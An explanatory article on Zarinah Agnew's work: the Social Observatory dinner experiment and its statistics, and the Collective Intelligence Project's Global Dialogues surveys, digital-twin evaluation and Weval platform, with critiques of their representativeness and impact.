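The setting also caused problems. The guests knew they were in an experiment and spent the meal trying to guess its purpose. When a table at the edge of the room broke by accident, they rushed to fix it because they thought this was the test. At least some guests had come through the Haight Street Commons Facebook group, so they may already have been unusually cooperative.

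Agnew told Currin that they would be "very wary of making any conclusions" until the experiment had run dozens of times with hundreds of people. The Observatory has published some results, but only as undated notes in the lab book. They cover 50 guests, so they must combine several dinners. There seems to be no journal article. The Social Observatory reports these counts:

| | Plated meal | Shared salad |
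|---|---|---|
| Guests | 24 | 26 |
| Gave more after the meal | 2 | 3 |
| Gave less after the meal | 1 | 4 |
| Kept some money, with no change | 4 | 2 |
| Extra money given | $1 | $18 |

The results do not support the idea that cooperating makes people more generous. At the shared tables, slightly more people became less generous than became more generous. Seven of the 26 guests there changed their minds, compared with 3 of 24, but a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.29 on Fisher's exact test). The $18 figure came from only three people.

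The measure was also poor. Judging by the counts, 17 guests in each group gave the full $5 both times. They could have given more the second time only by adding their own money, so the experiment could detect a fall in generosity much more easily than a rise. A larger sum, or a cause that divided opinion more, would have left room for change in both directions.

### What more dinners could show

Repeating the dinner would help, but less than the number of guests suggests. People at the same table hear the same jokes and may influence one another, so eight guests at one table give a researcher less evidence than eight people who have never met.

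As a hypothetical example, suppose that the Observatory held 30 dinners. It would have 480 guests but only 60 tables, 30 of each kind. Suppose also that the choices of people at the same table had a correlation of 0.1, which means that a tenth of the variation in giving was between tables rather than between people at the same table. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (guests per table − 1) × correlation = 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7

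Dividing 480 by 1.7 gives about 282, so the data would be about as informative as data from 282 independent guests. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. If the correlation were 0.3, the 480 guests would be equivalent to only about 155 independent guests. At a correlation of 0.1, the 50 guests in the lab book are equivalent to about 29.

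The real experiment could do somewhat better than this. Each guest's first donation gives a baseline for the second, and comparing two tables on the same evening controls for anything that affected the whole room, such as the broken table. But Agnew was right that it would take dozens of dinners, and the analysis would have to use the table rather than the guest as the unit of treatment.

### The science hotel

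Agnew had a larger plan for the hotel rooms upstairs. Guests would stay for up to a month, taking part in experiments and designing their own, in a building full of sensors that tracked where people went. Agnew called this "an actual observatory". Studies could have run much longer than a dinner, but consent would have been harder to handle, because residents can't leave an experiment as easily as dinner guests can.

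The plan probably did not get far at the Red Victorian. Agnew described the sensors to Currin as a goal, and the hotel had been closed for six months by the time Currin's article came out in September 2020. The lab book lists other experiments under the Social Observatory's name, including a "financial diet", an "all-or-nothing wine box" and one on breaking a habit.

More recently the Social Science Observatory has held public conversations, such as *Social Science in the Wild*, an event about non-profits. *Experimental Governance in the Wild*, one of Agnew's lectures at the London college Newspeak House, covers communes, social experiments and prefiguration, which means running a group now the way its members would like a whole society to work.

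## Global surveys and tests of AI models at CIP

Agnew's best-documented work at CIP is on the Global Dialogues surveys. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield (2026) thanks CIP's team, "especially Zarinah Agnew", for developing the project, its questionnaires and its partnerships. Evan Hadfield is CIP's projects lead, so this credit comes from a close colleague.

Other colleagues do much of the public-facing work. Audrey Tang announced Global Dialogues at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, and Divya Siddarth presents it to AI companies. Joal Stein, who runs communications, maintains the website and the open data.

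Little of CIP's output is published under Agnew's name. They signed one post on CIP's blog, about the survey findings and how CIP uses them, and discussed the project in interviews. Agnew does not appear to be an author of any research paper from 2025 or 2026. CIP publishes most of its reports in the organisation's name, so it is safest to treat its digital-twin test and its evaluation platform, Weval, as collective work.

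### How a Global Dialogues round works

CIP ran a round about every two months in 2025, with roughly 1,000 people each time. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, describes the process for Prolific, the company that recruits the participants:

1. CIP writes the questions. According to CIP's *Global Dialogues*, some recur in every round to track changes in opinion, and outside organisations, including AI companies, can submit their own.
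2. Software and human translators put the questions into seven languages.
3. Prolific fills a quota for each region of the world. Southeast Asia has about 8.5% of the world's population, for example, so it supplies 8.5% of the sample. Where Prolific has many participants, it also balances the sample by sex and country. Where it has few, anyone in the region can join until the places run out.
4. Participants spend about 30 minutes on Remesh, an online discussion platform. They answer set questions and also write answers in their own words, which Remesh translates for the others.
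5. Participants vote on one another's written answers. Nobody could read all 1,000, so an algorithm uses the votes to predict how widely people would agree with each answer, and ranks the answers accordingly.

The whole process takes one or two weeks. Banks says global research on this scale usually takes three to six months, though Prolific stands to benefit from the comparison.

CIP calls this deliberation, and says it brings out the views people hold after considering disagreement. That description fits the written answers better than the percentages CIP usually publicises, which come from set questions, as in an ordinary poll. At an event recorded in OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* (2025), Tang said that polarised people in Taiwan had moved closer together after talking in facilitated groups of ten. CIP is attempting something similar with thousands of people in Global Dialogues, but voting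 on strangers' answers for half an hour is a much weaker form of discussion, and the Taiwanese results may not carry over.

### Findings on trust, emotional support and consciousness

In the signed post, Agnew argues that people trust AI chatbots much more than the companies behind them. CIP later combined all seven rounds in its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, and most of the figures are close:

| Finding | Agnew's post | 2025 index |
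|---|---|---|
| Trust AI chatbots | 56.6% | 55% |
| Trust AI companies | 34.6% | about 34% |
| Use AI for emotional support every week | "nearly half" | 43% |
| Have felt that an AI understood their emotions or seemed conscious | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| Would personally consider a romantic relationship with an AI | more than 1 in 10 | 11% |

The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in companies is the best supported of these findings, because it appeared in three separate rounds. But part of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. According to CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people said how far they trusted chatbots "to act in their best interests" and how far they trusted companies "to do what is right". Somebody could find a chatbot helpful and still doubt that its maker behaves well in general. Tang said the gap exists because a chatbot responds to each person's needs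 at once, while a company doesn't.

Agnew also reports that 37% of people think AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. CIP's review of the year, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58% for almost the same statement, and the index gives 58% as the share of people who trust chatbots more than elected representatives. CIP has probably mixed up two results. Banks reports that 58% trust their chatbots and 30% trust their representatives, which does not mean that 58% trust chatbots *more*. CIP has also written that agreement with the statement about decisions rose only slightly from round to round, which is hard to reconcile with a jump from 37% to 58%. Siddarth gave a figure of "nearly 40%" in All Tech Is Human's *Divya Siddarth profile interview*, so Agnew's number looks right.

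In the same interview, Siddarth said that one in three adults uses AI for emotional support weekly, while Agnew wrote "nearly half". The index figure, 43%, is between these two figures. They may have used different survey rounds, but neither said which.

Agnew introduces the 36.3% figure by saying that a third of people "have considered that AI might be conscious", but the question also covered people who had felt that an AI understood their emotions. Someone who found a chatbot perceptive but never thought it conscious could truthfully answer yes. Some of the explanations that participants supported suggest that this happened, such as that the AI "was able to give the feedback I expected", which is praise for a useful tool. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the share who had thought an AI seemed conscious, and the true share could be much lower.

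Agnew then asks what would persuade people that an AI was conscious, and names learning and adaptation as the strongest sign, at 54.3%. But the same post gives a higher figure, 58.3%, for spontaneous questions that suggest curiosity. The list otherwise runs from highest to lowest, and the 58.3% appears between 54.3% and 49.5%, so it may be a misprint for a number in that range. The mistake hardly affects Agnew's main point, that behaviour convinces people more than expressions of empathy do, because empathy came last at 36.5%.

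In the fifth round, CIP and the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that uses AI to study animal communication, asked 1,057 people in 67 countries about understanding other species. According to CIP's *Global Dialogues: Bridging Worlds*, about 70% wanted to know what animals think and feel, and 85% wanted rules on how companies that profit from animals could communicate with them. The sixth round was about AI agents, which act on a person's behalf by making bookings or transferring money.

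The index also covers work and children. About 55% of people expected AI to make good jobs harder to find, and 28% expected the opposite. While 80.7% saw AI as a valuable educational tool for children, 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it. Parents were nonetheless more likely than other adults to use AI companions themselves (54.5% compared with 42.2%).

### How well 1,000 people represent the world

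If CIP had drawn 1,000 people at random from the whole world, the 37% figure would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But 1,000 people spread over 70 countries average only 14 per country, and the margin for a typical country would be about 25 points. A single round therefore provides very little information about most countries.

The sample is not random either. Hadfield scored each round from 0 to 1 on how closely it matches the world's population. The score is 1 minus the share of the sample that would have to move to other categories for a perfect match. The rounds averaged 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 when Hadfield divided people by country, gender and age together. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach only 0.79 on that last measure, because there are 2,699 categories.

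Researchers can correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but the results then depend heavily on a small number of answers. Hadfield estimates that after weighting by country, gender and age, an average round is about as precise as a random sample of 189 people. That would widen the margin on the 37% from 3 points to about 7. So few respondents are rural that weighting by country and by urban or rural home reduces the equivalent sample to about 96, which would widen the margin to nearly 10 points.

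The larger problem, which no margin of error includes, is that participants are people who take online studies, and they probably use AI more than their neighbours do. Weighting by age and country cannot correct for this. Telephone surveys can reach some of the people CIP misses. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, mostly by phone.

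CIP describes Global Dialogues as "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. Hadfield's results only partly support this. The rounds match the world's population better than the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study, because they include more countries. But an average wave of that survey has about 57,600 respondents, which gives an effective sample of about 5,700 after weighting, 30 times the size of CIP's. CIP also overstated participation in its review of 2025, which reported "over 10,000 participants" in six rounds. Hadfield's figures for all seven rounds add up to about 7,500.

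An independent survey gives some support to Agnew's figure for trust in chatbots. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that 46% of people across 47 countries were willing to trust AI systems, about 10 points below Agnew's figure. But the share was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. Most of the world's people live in emerging economies, and CIP's regional quotas follow world population, so its higher figure is roughly what one would expect. The questions differ too much for a closer comparison, since Gillespie and colleagues asked about relying on AI systems or sharing information with them.

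### Agnew's case for fast public input

Agnew thinks public participation has a bad reputation among AI developers because people associate it with long surveys and expensive focus groups, and worry that it slows progress. In Agnew's view, participation must be fast and easy, and must connect directly to how AI models perform. Developers can read a report on public opinion and carry on as before, but a test that scores their models is harder to ignore because they already use such tests to compare and improve their products.

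Speed has a practical benefit because AI companies release new models every few months, and a study that takes a year may describe people's reactions to products that no longer exist. But a fast process leaves participants less time to learn about a subject and change their minds, which are the usual reasons for preferring deliberation to polling.

In an interview with the conference series World Summit AI (2025), Agnew called Global Dialogues part of the infrastructure "to coordinate as a species". They most feared a society with weak institutions and growing gaps in wealth, where AI had left people with separate versions of the truth. They argued that artificial general intelligence, like consciousness, may have no clear threshold. They saw the question of its arrival date as a distraction and thought people would do better to prepare for living alongside unfamiliar kinds of intelligence.

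### Turning survey answers into a test of digital twins

CIP's main attempt to connect the surveys to model performance is a test of digital twins, AI models that answer as a particular person or group would. A government might use one to predict how rural voters would react to a climate policy. If the model is wrong about them, the policy could fail or cause a backlash. CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes the test:

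1. CIP chooses a group from its survey data, such as young urban women in the United States.
2. The model receives a description of the group and its real answers to several questions.
3. CIP then asks the model about a question whose results it has not seen, such as how acceptable it is to form an emotional bond with a chatbot. The model has to predict what percentage of the group chose each answer.
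4. CIP compares the prediction with the real percentages.

It then checks whether extra information about a group improves the predictions, and whether the model predicts some populations better than others.

CIP's introduction to the test does not specify how it scores the comparison. One simple way is to add up the differences between the predicted and actual percentages and halve the total. This is the same measure of distance that Hadfield uses for samples. Here is an invented example:

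| Answer | Actual | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Neutral | 25% | 30% | 0% |
| Unacceptable | 35% | 20% | 0% |

Model A's error is (10 + 5 + 15) ÷ 2 = 15 points. Model B correctly names the most popular answer but predicts that everyone in the group chose it, so its error is (60 + 25 + 35) ÷ 2 = 60 points. Scoring the whole distribution therefore penalises a model for stereotyping a group, which testing only the majority view would not do.

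This method is less reliable for small groups. If the group in the example had 20 members, chance variation in the survey percentages would cause even a model that exactly predicted the true views of all such women to miss by about 12 points on average. Model A, which missed by 15, would look only slightly worse than a perfect model. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a proportional round would include around 40 of them, and very few would be young urban women. CIP can reduce the problem by using broader groups, but these hide more of the differences that the test is supposed to find. CIP's data are also public, so a newer model may have been trained on the answers.

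CIP planned a leaderboard but does not appear to have published any scores. Other researchers' results suggest that the task is hard. The best model at the time scored 40.80 out of 100 on *SimBench*, a test that combines 20 datasets of human behaviour. Models had particular trouble predicting the behaviour of specific demographic groups, which is the ability CIP wants to measure. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where most people agreed, but worsened them where opinion was divided.

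Digital twins of individuals have a related weakness. Toubia (2025) found that twins given detailed information about a person were no more accurate than simple personas given only the person's demographics. The extra detail made them better at telling people apart, but not by enough to capture one person's judgement. According to a summary in the Living Library, a digest of governance research, the work covered 19 preregistered studies, and the correlation between twins and their humans was only about 0.20. The twins did worse on political questions than on social ones. They also did worse for people with less education, lower incomes and less moderate politics, so a government that used them to consult the public would be most likely to misjudge the people it already hears from least.

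### Weval

Weval is a free platform where people without technical training can write tests for AI models. CIP's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives the hypothetical example of a doctor in Mumbai whose chatbot blames a patient's joint pain on malnutrition and poor sanitation, overlooking the autoimmune diseases common in women of her age. The doctor could describe cases like this one and say what a good answer should contain. Weval would then run the cases on the most popular models and score their answers against the doctor's criteria. Each test joins a public library, and CIP combines the results into leaderboards.

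CIP's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* justifies it on the grounds that companies test general abilities such as mathematics and coding well but can't write a test for every place and profession.

In its review of 2025, CIP describes projects in Sri Lanka, India and the United States. Before Sri Lanka's local elections that year, it worked with civil society groups to test models on practical questions from voters. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when questions included local details. In India, the non-profit SimPPL tested AI models' advice on reproductive and maternal health in three languages, using questions reviewed by 20 medical professionals. In the United States, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in AI. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, and CIP reports more than 70% agreement across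 the political groups.

These tests use public input more directly than the digital-twin test, because the people who write them decide what counts as a good answer. But there are a very large number of responses to assess, and evaluators often use another AI model to apply the criteria. CIP has warned that AI judges are "individually fragile" and prone to bias, and recommends using several different models and checking their verdicts.

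### Objections from readers and researchers

One reader replied to Agnew's post that it was "deeply irresponsible" of CIP to normalise an inappropriate use of AI. The reader seems to object to people using chatbots for emotional support or romance. Reporting that people do this is not recommending it, and Agnew warns that people rely on chatbots for psychological support without the standards they would expect of critical infrastructure. CIP has also worked with mental health professionals on a Weval test of how models respond to suicidal or psychotic users. The criticism is stronger when applied to the phrase "emotional infrastructure", which makes using chatbots this way sound established and necessary. Inflated figures would also make it seem more normal than it is.

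Another reader, who was promoting their own project, complained that CIP controls the topics and who participates, and offers few ways to turn discussion into action. The complaint about topics is partly fair. Participants can write what they like in their answers, but CIP and its partners choose the questions, and those partners can include the companies whose products are being discussed.

Researchers have raised the deeper problem that digital twins predict people's views without giving them any power. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) cite CIP's test and object that people being simulated cannot see or correct what a model generates for them. Their platform lets users edit or withdraw what an AI agent writes on their behalf. Even so, agents working alone tended to sound alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase.

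CIP would presumably reply that governments and companies will use digital twins anyway, so somebody must check them. This is a good reason to have the test. But an institution that sees a high score could also decide it no longer needs to ask people, and then nobody would notice when people's views changed.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people help divide a budget for AI safety using three methods: joining the discussion, sending an AI agent to represent them, or giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, but the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. Unlike the groups in CIP's test, these participants had briefed their agents in an interview.

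### Whether developers have acted on the results

CIP says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used Global Dialogues findings to question their assumptions and plan evaluations, and that Weval results influenced how developers adjusted and released models. In making these claims, CIP does not identify a specific model that was changed because of a specific finding. More than 500 people entered a contest to build things with the survey data, and OpenAI hosted the awards. This shows interest in the project, but not that anyone based a decision on it.

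CIP's earlier projects have clearer results. Anthropic trained a model on the public's constitution, and Siddarth credits public assemblies in Taiwan with helping to shape a law against deepfake scams. In both cases an institution that could act was involved from the start. CIP now invites developers to join Global Dialogues as a "committed audience", which means they promise to consider the public's views when making decisions but don't have to follow them.
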